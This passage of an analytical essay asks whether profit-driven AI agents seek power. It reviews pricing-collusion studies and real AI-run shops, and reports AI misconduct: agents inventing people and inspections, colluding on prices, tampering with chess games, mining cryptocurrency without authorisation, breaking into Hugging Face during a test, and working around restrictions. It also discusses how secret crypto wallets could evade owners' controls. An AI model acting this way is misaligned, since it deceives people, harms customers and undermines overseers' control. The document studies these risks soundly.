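Chess also makes taking power from an opponent unusually attractive, because one player's win is the other's loss. An engine that captures everything it can is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would behave if it could gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

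### A narrow goal in a wide domain

A chess engine is safe because its domain is narrow, and a narrow goal doesn't provide the same protection. "Make as much money as possible" is about as simple a goal as "win at chess", and both come down to a single number. But a chess engine can only make moves on the board, while a program trying to make money could deal with suppliers, file patents, forge invoices or influence members of parliament. A program that plays a hundred board games has a hundred goals but still acts only within those games, whereas a robot whose single goal is to fetch coffee has to deal with doors, stairs and people who can switch it off.

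If developers gave the goal of winning the next chess game to an agent that could also send emails and run programs, it could rent more computers, study its opponent's private notes, or edit the file that records the position. General reasoning models asked to win at chess have sometimes tampered with the game.

The engine's safety record is therefore not evidence that the money-making agent would be safe. Pricing programs are a closer comparison because they also pursue profit, though in a domain almost as narrow as chess.

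### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set two simple learning programs to compete in a simulated market. Each program ran one firm and chose among 15 prices in every period. It remembered only the two prices from the period before. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

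The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. With 15 prices for each firm, there are 225 situations, and 15 possible actions in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After every period, the program updates the entry for what it has just done:

New value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the discount factor (0.95). Suppose an entry is 5, and the program earns a profit of 0.3 and arrives in a situation whose best entry is 6. The evidence from this period is then 0.3 + (0.95 × 6) = 6, and the entry rises to (0.85 × 5) + (0.15 × 6) = 5.15. At first the program chooses prices at random, but it does this less often over time, and after a million periods it does so less than 2% of the time.

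Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms that competed normally would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across 1,000 runs, the average was 85%, so each firm earned over 40% more than it would have by competing. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

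High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, its price dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut cost the first program more than it gained.

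Two further tests supported this reading. Programs that couldn't remember past prices set prices near competitive levels, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profits. In either case, the prospect of retaliation wouldn't deter a program from cutting its price.

### Whether the programs really threaten each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got similarly high prices. But in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), they reject the idea that the programs had learned to punish each other. They stopped the programs from learning further and then tested what each would do.

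When they forced a program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its own price, just as it did after a price cut. That would be an odd response if its purpose were to discourage undercutting. They also calculated the most profitable way for each program to exploit its rival. A single-period price cut usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they never tried that plan.

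Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired programs that had not trained together. Their measure of collusion, which compares prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each program had learned a routine that worked only with its original partner.

The two studies partly conflict. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half their sessions neither program could have done better against the other, and that the losses in the rest were small. The newer study trained its programs under somewhat different rules, so its 17.5% figure may not apply to Calvano's programs. More capable programs may learn real deterrence. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that in some runs learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, with neither able to gain by changing its strategy.

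Customers pay the same high price either way, but the dispute matters for the argument about power. A program that cut its price to discipline a rival would have a very small instrumental goal, influencing another firm in order to profit, which a program merely following a routine would lack.

Even simpler programs can raise prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate how sales depend on price and then charge the price that looks most profitable. They don't use punishment or learned threats. Such a program can misjudge the effect of its own price because it ignores its competitors. If two shops happen to raise their prices together, neither loses many customers to the other, so each program estimates that charging more has little effect on sales.

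### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulated firms don't face the complications of a real market, so evidence from real shops is especially valuable. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) reports that the software raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

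Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it adjusted them and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

Well-run stations might both buy software and earn more for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from how widely its brand had done so. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Where all the stations in a small market had adopted the software, margins were almost 40% higher than where none had.

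The most informative result is that the software had no effect at stations without competitors. If it had raised margins by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too. In markets where all the stations used the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulated programs reacted to price cuts and rises in the same way, so the stations' behaviour looks more like deterrence than theirs does. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as they might if the programs needed time to learn.

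Another possible explanation is that competing stations were running similar code, perhaps with shared data, rather than programs that had independently learned to cooperate. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought their software from the same company, a2i Systems. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so the finding that prices rose is much firmer than any account of why. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anti-competitively.

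### Trading programs

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every unit they buy pushes the price up by $1. If each buys four units, the price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a unit, or $16 each. If each buys three units, the price rises by $6, and each makes $18. But if one trader buys four while the other buys three, the first makes $20 and the second $15. Each is therefore tempted to buy four, although both make more if they each buy three.

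Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning programs in a more complicated version of this market and ran it 1,000 times. Other traders bought and sold at random, which the researchers call noise. When there was little noise, the programs traded cautiously and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. If the price moved unexpectedly far, both briefly traded aggressively and then went back to trading cautiously. When the researchers hid the previous period's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the programs had been using the price to monitor each other.

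When there was a lot of noise, the programs also made extra profits, but because of a learning error. A program that places a large order and is unlucky may lose so much that it never tries one again, so it never learns that the loss was only bad luck. If it is lucky, it repeats the order and soon learns what the order is really worth. Over time both programs trade too cautiously, which is what a cartel would want. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

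In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), one of these researchers describes newer work with programs that can plan ahead. These learned to push a price up together and then sell gradually, taking money from traders who buy whatever has been rising. Like the simpler programs, they coordinated without communicating. Planning also made the market more volatile, a harm the simpler programs had not caused.

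Goldstein argues that we can learn a good deal about real markets from such experiments because the programs, unlike people, can't distinguish a laboratory from the real world. That is an advantage over tests of language-model agents, some of which recognised that their customers were imaginary. But even if a program behaves the same way in both places, the real market can be very different. The programs in the original study needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into stable behaviour in a market whose rules never changed, while real traders face new rivals and new rules long before that.

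### Harm without reaching for power

All these programs had very little to work with.

| Program | What it can observe | What it can do | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | The position | Make a legal move | Only the opponent in the game |
| Simulated pricing program | Both firms' last prices | Choose one of 15 prices | Customers |
| Simulated trading program | The last price and the asset's value | Choose one of 15 order sizes | Other traders |

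The pricing and trading programs harmed others by taking only permitted actions. They had no way to bribe a regulator or copy themselves to another computer, so the fact that they didn't is almost no evidence of what a more capable profit-seeker would do. They do show that an agent can take money from people without wanting power or even knowing that other people exist.

This is a problem for the MIRI employee's suggestion of checking every output in advance. Each of the 15 prices is legal and harmless by itself. The harm comes from charging high prices period after period while a competitor does the same. Checking each output would still rule out the extinction the employee feared, but it could miss the collusion.

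A narrow program could learn to avoid shutdown. Suppose an owner switched off a pricing program for 1,000 periods whenever it charged more than 1.90, and the program's training took the lost profit into account. The program would learn to charge no more than 1.90, just as a program that plays Pac-Man learns to avoid ghosts, without any concept of a switch. The owner would not need to worry, because the program could keep running only by charging what the owner wanted, whereas an agent that could also send emails might find other ways to keep running.

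### What competition law can do

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, but programs can learn to keep prices high without one. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that in most places a company could legally adopt pricing software on its own. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) criticises the law's focus on overt communication, because learning programs exchange information through the market. But it also warns against banning all such exchange, because programs need it to adapt to the market.

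The American cases of 2026 are mostly about a more familiar practice, competitors using the same supplier. In June, Californian drivers filed a proposed class action against petrol retailers including Walmart, Marathon and BP, as PYMNTS reported in *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). The drivers accuse the retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to the software company Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. These are allegations, and the case could fail.

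The Justice Department says existing law covers firms that fix prices through software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, quotes an official's advice that companies should "know what data go into" their pricing tools. In its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. A federal court also allowed several states to proceed with their own claims. This approach could address shared data, but it would do much less about two separate programs that learned to keep prices high by themselves.

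Regulators could instead test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, as Clark and Ershov suggest. They would have to choose the other programs in the test carefully, because the programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study colluded with familiar partners and mostly stopped when paired with new ones. Tests that rely on real prices can also miss collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that if an auditor doesn't know a seller's costs, a collusive price can look like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs.

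### Whether useful AI can stay narrow

If these systems don't seek power because their domains are narrow, one solution would be to build only narrow systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow systems could be enough. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited time and resources. Together they could eventually do anything people want, including designing new services, without any single agent having long-term plans of its own.

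A company that wanted to make money could then buy separate services for pricing, advertising and purchasing. None of them would gain from controlling the government, because human managers would do the planning for the company's profits as a whole. Drexler claims that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without a general agent, not that building one is impossible.

This seems a sound answer to the claim that advanced AI must be a single powerful agent. But separate services can still do harm together that none of them would do alone, as in the pricing studies.

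In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen disputes the idea that AI will remain a tool. Gwern argues that tools that only give advice will lose out to agents that act for themselves, because the tools have to wait for a human to act. Agents will also become more intelligent, on this view, because they can choose what to compute, which data to study and which experiments to run. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to build agents comes from people who prefer systems that work better.

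Evidence from petrol stations partly supports this argument. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers of pricing software, a large majority of buyers let it set prices without human intervention. A program that changes prices throughout the day would lose much of its value if a manager had to approve each change. But the software still sets only petrol prices. Competition clearly pushes businesses towards autonomous systems, but they would need a further reason to adopt general ones. The most likely reason is that the parts of a business depend on each other. The right price depends on what suppliers charge and what the business has promised in its advertisements, so one agent that handles pricing, supply and advertising may do better than three services that don't share information. This is much easier to imagine than it was in 2016, because language models can now run a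 whole simulated shop.

Dou and colleagues suggest a reason competition might not always favour better systems. If one trader adopted a superior program, the others would have to follow, and most of the profits they were all making would disappear. They might therefore all keep their basic programs. This arrangement would be fragile, though, because the first to upgrade could earn a great deal before the others caught up.

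Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants developers to build very capable systems that don't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part develops theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Unlike Drexler's services, a Scientist AI could know about almost any subject. Its safety would come from having no goals in the world and very few ways to affect it.

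An owner could ask such a system how a 5% price cut would affect profits, and it would give an estimate without trying to influence the decision. But a simple program could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would earn the most money and then taking that action. Although the system would still have no goal, the two together would behave very much like a money-maximiser. Keeping the system safe therefore depends on controlling how people use it as well as how they build it.

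Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. A company could then keep its money-making agent while an independent system that doesn't benefit from the profits checked its plans. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, because small risks add up. A low limit would also block some harmless, profitable actions, which gives the company a reason to raise it.

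## AI agents in real businesses and real incidents

Since 2025, language-model agents have run vending machines, a gift shop and a café with real money and real customers. The first of these agents gave away so much that they couldn't make a profit, whereas agents in simulated businesses lied to suppliers and fixed prices. The clearest cases of agents taking things nobody had offered them come from training runs and safety tests.

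### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop. Claudius had an unbounded goal. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

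Claudius didn't behave like a maximiser. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get one free. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Its biggest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius bought many and sold them for less than it had paid.

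Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. For a few hours it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

In a second phase, Anthropic ran Claudius on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a much more successful business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London and few loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

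A second agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was supposed to make Claudius stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It also urged Claudius to "build the empire", an alarming phrase that referred to a few office fridges.

The agents broke or nearly broke the law, apparently without meaning to. They agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, and cancelled it when an employee told them about the ban. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ anyone. An agent with a profit goal and a poor knowledge of the law can therefore break it for reasons that have little to do with greed.

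### The newsroom machine

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test a vending machine run by an AI agent in their newsroom. Joanna Stern reported in the newspaper in December 2025 that within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that the reporters had persuaded it to buy for marketing. One reporter convinced it in a long conversation that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free.

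The newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge, held out longer. The reporter who had invented the Soviet story then produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the CEO's authority and stopped all profit-making sales. After discussing it with Claudius, Cash accepted the decision, and everything was free again. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Losing control of prices to an imaginary board was about the worst thing that could happen to an agent that cared about profit. Cash could have asked Andon Labs whether the board existed, but it gave way instead. This is evidence against a strong drive to keep power, although a more capable agent that wanted to keep its position would have been better at spotting the forgery.

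### Seven machines and $14,000 in sales

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 to more than 500 users, across six language models. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

One agent held a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, and it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay that $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether this was financially sensible, the agent calculated that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice, then cancelled the orders.

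A customer had earlier asked this agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent then gave much more weight to those scores than to profit. This resembles the worry that an agent trained to make money might end up pursuing something correlated with profit instead, though here a customer caused the change in conversation. Reminding the agents of their profit goal often helped, which suggests that they understood the goal but easily stopped attending to it.

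The agents also lied. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented technical details when questioned. Another made up four employees with names and job titles, and a third produced a fake safety inspection. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to satisfy the person it was talking to.

Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking. Agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as any business would, but none refused maintenance or shutdown, or tried to collect sensitive information. In one office, two agents worked under a third for months without trying to bypass its decisions. Another agent created a board of directors and made a customer its chairman. When a staff member threatened the GPT-5 agent with permanent shutdown for lying, it offered to stop using the imaginary tool and went back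 to the order it was working on.

This is useful evidence because Andon Labs looked for plans to gain power and gave the agents a place for notes that they were told nobody else could read. But these agents sold Cybertrucks for a dollar, so they may have lacked the ability to plan for power rather than a reason to want it.

### Luna and Mona

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna found builders and painters, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants, and it also kept ordering candles.

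By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent for five months comes to $37,500, so a human manager might have lost money too. But the reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and little worth buying. A human worker at the shop told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

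Luna has some power over people, because it manages their work and helps decide whether they keep their jobs. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (SFist, 2026) reported unequal pay, though in such a small shop it is hard to tell whether sex was the reason. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and that agents like Luna struggle to act without a direct prompt. Because Luna needs reminding even to use the authority it has, it is far from seizing more.

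Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, made a better start. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained food permits and hired baristas. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona sold a customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

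Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that old orders dropped out of the model's limited memory. By June, 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained, a fall of about 94%, although much of the money had gone on setting up the café. Andon Labs had by then replaced Google's Gemini with GPT-5.5, and a barista found that the new model focused much more on stock levels and on whether he had tried to sell each table a bun.

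In November, the café still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The misconduct reported at the café is minor. Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) recounts that when a visitor asked whether it wanted to make a lot of money, Mona replied that the café needed money to survive but that it didn't want to be greedy. The agent in the thought experiment wants to survive in order to make money. Mona instead described money as a means to survival, though a model's statements about its aims are weak evidence of its actual aims.

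### Why the real agents were generous

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That would explain why the agents gave in to customers, but the models that acted ruthlessly in simulations are trained to be helpful too. The real shops also differed from the simulations in several other ways.

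The most important difference between the real businesses and the simulations is probably the model. Project Vend used models from 2025, while most of the worst conduct in simulation came from Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran Project Vend for a time, refused on ethical grounds to fix prices in a simulation. GPT-5.5, which took over the café, never colluded in the simulated tests and refunded every customer who asked. Both models behaved mildly in both settings, so the worse conduct in simulation may have little to do with whether the money was real. A real shop run by Opus 5 would be a much better test, but nobody has published results from one.

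The instructions also differed. Vending-Bench agents were told to do "whatever it takes", and in the competitive version the losers would be shut down. Mona's developers told it to be friendly and easygoing as well as profitable. An agent that faithfully followed the Vending-Bench instructions would be harder on people than one that faithfully followed Mona's.

The real agents also had to deal with employees at AI companies, who tried to trick them several times a day. A model trained to satisfy whoever is talking to it will naturally lose money in that position. The simulated agents mostly dealt with suppliers and competitors, and could gain by bargaining with them.

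Human checks stopped some plans from taking effect. Someone impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5, but a human had to approve each purchase and no order went through. The onion contract might have gone ahead if nobody in the office had known about an obscure law.

A generous agent can be as unsafe as a ruthless one. An agent that invents a safety inspection to please a customer and one that invents a rival's quote to please its owner are both willing to lie when it helps with what they are doing. If developers made the first agent care more about profit without making it more honest, it might start to behave like the second.

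### ROME and unrequested resources

Someone once asked Luna why it didn't just mine Bitcoin and keep the shop as a hobby. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, answers that a real business "teaches me things pure computation can't". Mining means using computers to do the calculations that maintain a cryptocurrency's records, in return for new coins. At least one agent seems to have tried mining without anyone suggesting it.

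ROME is an AI agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and use computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes a burst of security alerts from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They then compared the alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious activity coincided with ROME's use of its tools. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either.

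This is the closest real case to the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The researchers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training the agent by reinforcement learning. I think that goes further than their evidence. Resources are instrumentally useful only if the agent can use them for its goal, and nothing in the account suggests that ROME had a use for coins. Mining also took computing power away from its training. ROME may have been trying out commands that were common in its training data, or have run someone else's program without recognising what it did. The case shows that an agent can take valuable resources without being told to, but not that this agent wanted to be rich.

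### Limited tasks that got out of hand

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The safety test had seemed like a good example of a limited task, because it had a set of problems and an end. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

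METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. The certainty argument about bounded goals applies here, because an agent whose only goal is to pass one test, but which doesn't know what counts as passing, has a reason to obtain the scoring rules. If the rules are on a computer the agent isn't allowed to enter, access to that computer becomes an instrumental goal. Limiting the task gave very little protection in this case, because the limit on the means the agents could use failed.

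The same finding also counts against the most frightening reading, that the agents wanted lasting power, because such agents could have found much better uses for access to Hugging Face than learning about their marks. Roughly 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, so even similar agents in the same situation didn't all behave alike.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less dramatic cases. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended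 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent gains no money or influence from a false tip. These incidents are better evidence that agents treat restrictions as obstacles than that they seek power, but a power-seeking agent would be much more dangerous if it treated restrictions this way. Agents with small, dull tasks also do this, so owners can't prevent it just by assigning less ambitious tasks.

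Case reports like these show that agents sometimes take access or resources without permission, but they don't show how often. To work out the rate, we would also need to know the total number of runs. Ten incidents in 1,000 runs would be alarming, but ten in a billion might not be. Companies can also report only the incidents they detect, and the strangest ones get the most publicity.

A case report also cannot establish which goal produced the behaviour. METR could read the agents' reasoning, which is better than guessing from their actions, but written reasoning may leave out what caused a model's behaviour. Testing the goal's effect would require a controlled experiment.

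### Why cryptocurrency matters

People opened the bank account that holds Luna's money, and they can cancel the account's debit card at any time. Banks require customers to be people or companies, and an AI agent is neither. A court can also order a bank to freeze an account.

Cryptocurrency removes most of these obstacles. In a system such as Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep a shared record of how much money each address holds. Spending from an address requires its private key, a very long secret number. A program can create a key and an address in a moment, without giving a name or asking anyone's permission. The network checks that a payment has a valid signature made with the key, but not whether a human made the payment.

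An agent could therefore hold money that has no legal owner, or whose legal owner doesn't know it exists. It could keep paying for rented computers after its owner cancelled its card. Such money is a realistic version of the hidden $1 billion that made the agent with logarithmic utility far more willing to attempt a takeover.

The agent would still face practical problems. It has to store the key somewhere, and an owner who finds the key can take the money. Bitcoin's payment record is public, so investigators can follow the coins. Many sellers don't accept cryptocurrency, and large exchanges that swap it for ordinary money ask customers for identification. The companies that issue some dollar-linked coins can freeze them. An agent could get round several of these problems by paying a person to help.

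Owners who want an agent to use cryptocurrency can avoid giving it sole control of the wallet. A wallet can require two keys for each payment, one of them held by a human, and separate software can cap spending or allow payments only to approved addresses. The human-held key works like the human approval that stopped the $5 MacBooks, and it also fails if the human approves everything without looking. None of these controls apply to a wallet the agent has created secretly.

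To catch secret wallets, developers have to watch what the agent does with its computers. Blocking unapproved connections from training servers would make both mining and hidden payments harder, and a firewall first alerted ROME's developers. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose wider measures, including identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. Exchanges and companies that rent out computers could use such identifiers to ask which person or company is responsible for an agent before doing business with it. A rogue agent would have a strong reason to hide its identifier, so these companies would also need to check the identity of customers who claim to be human.
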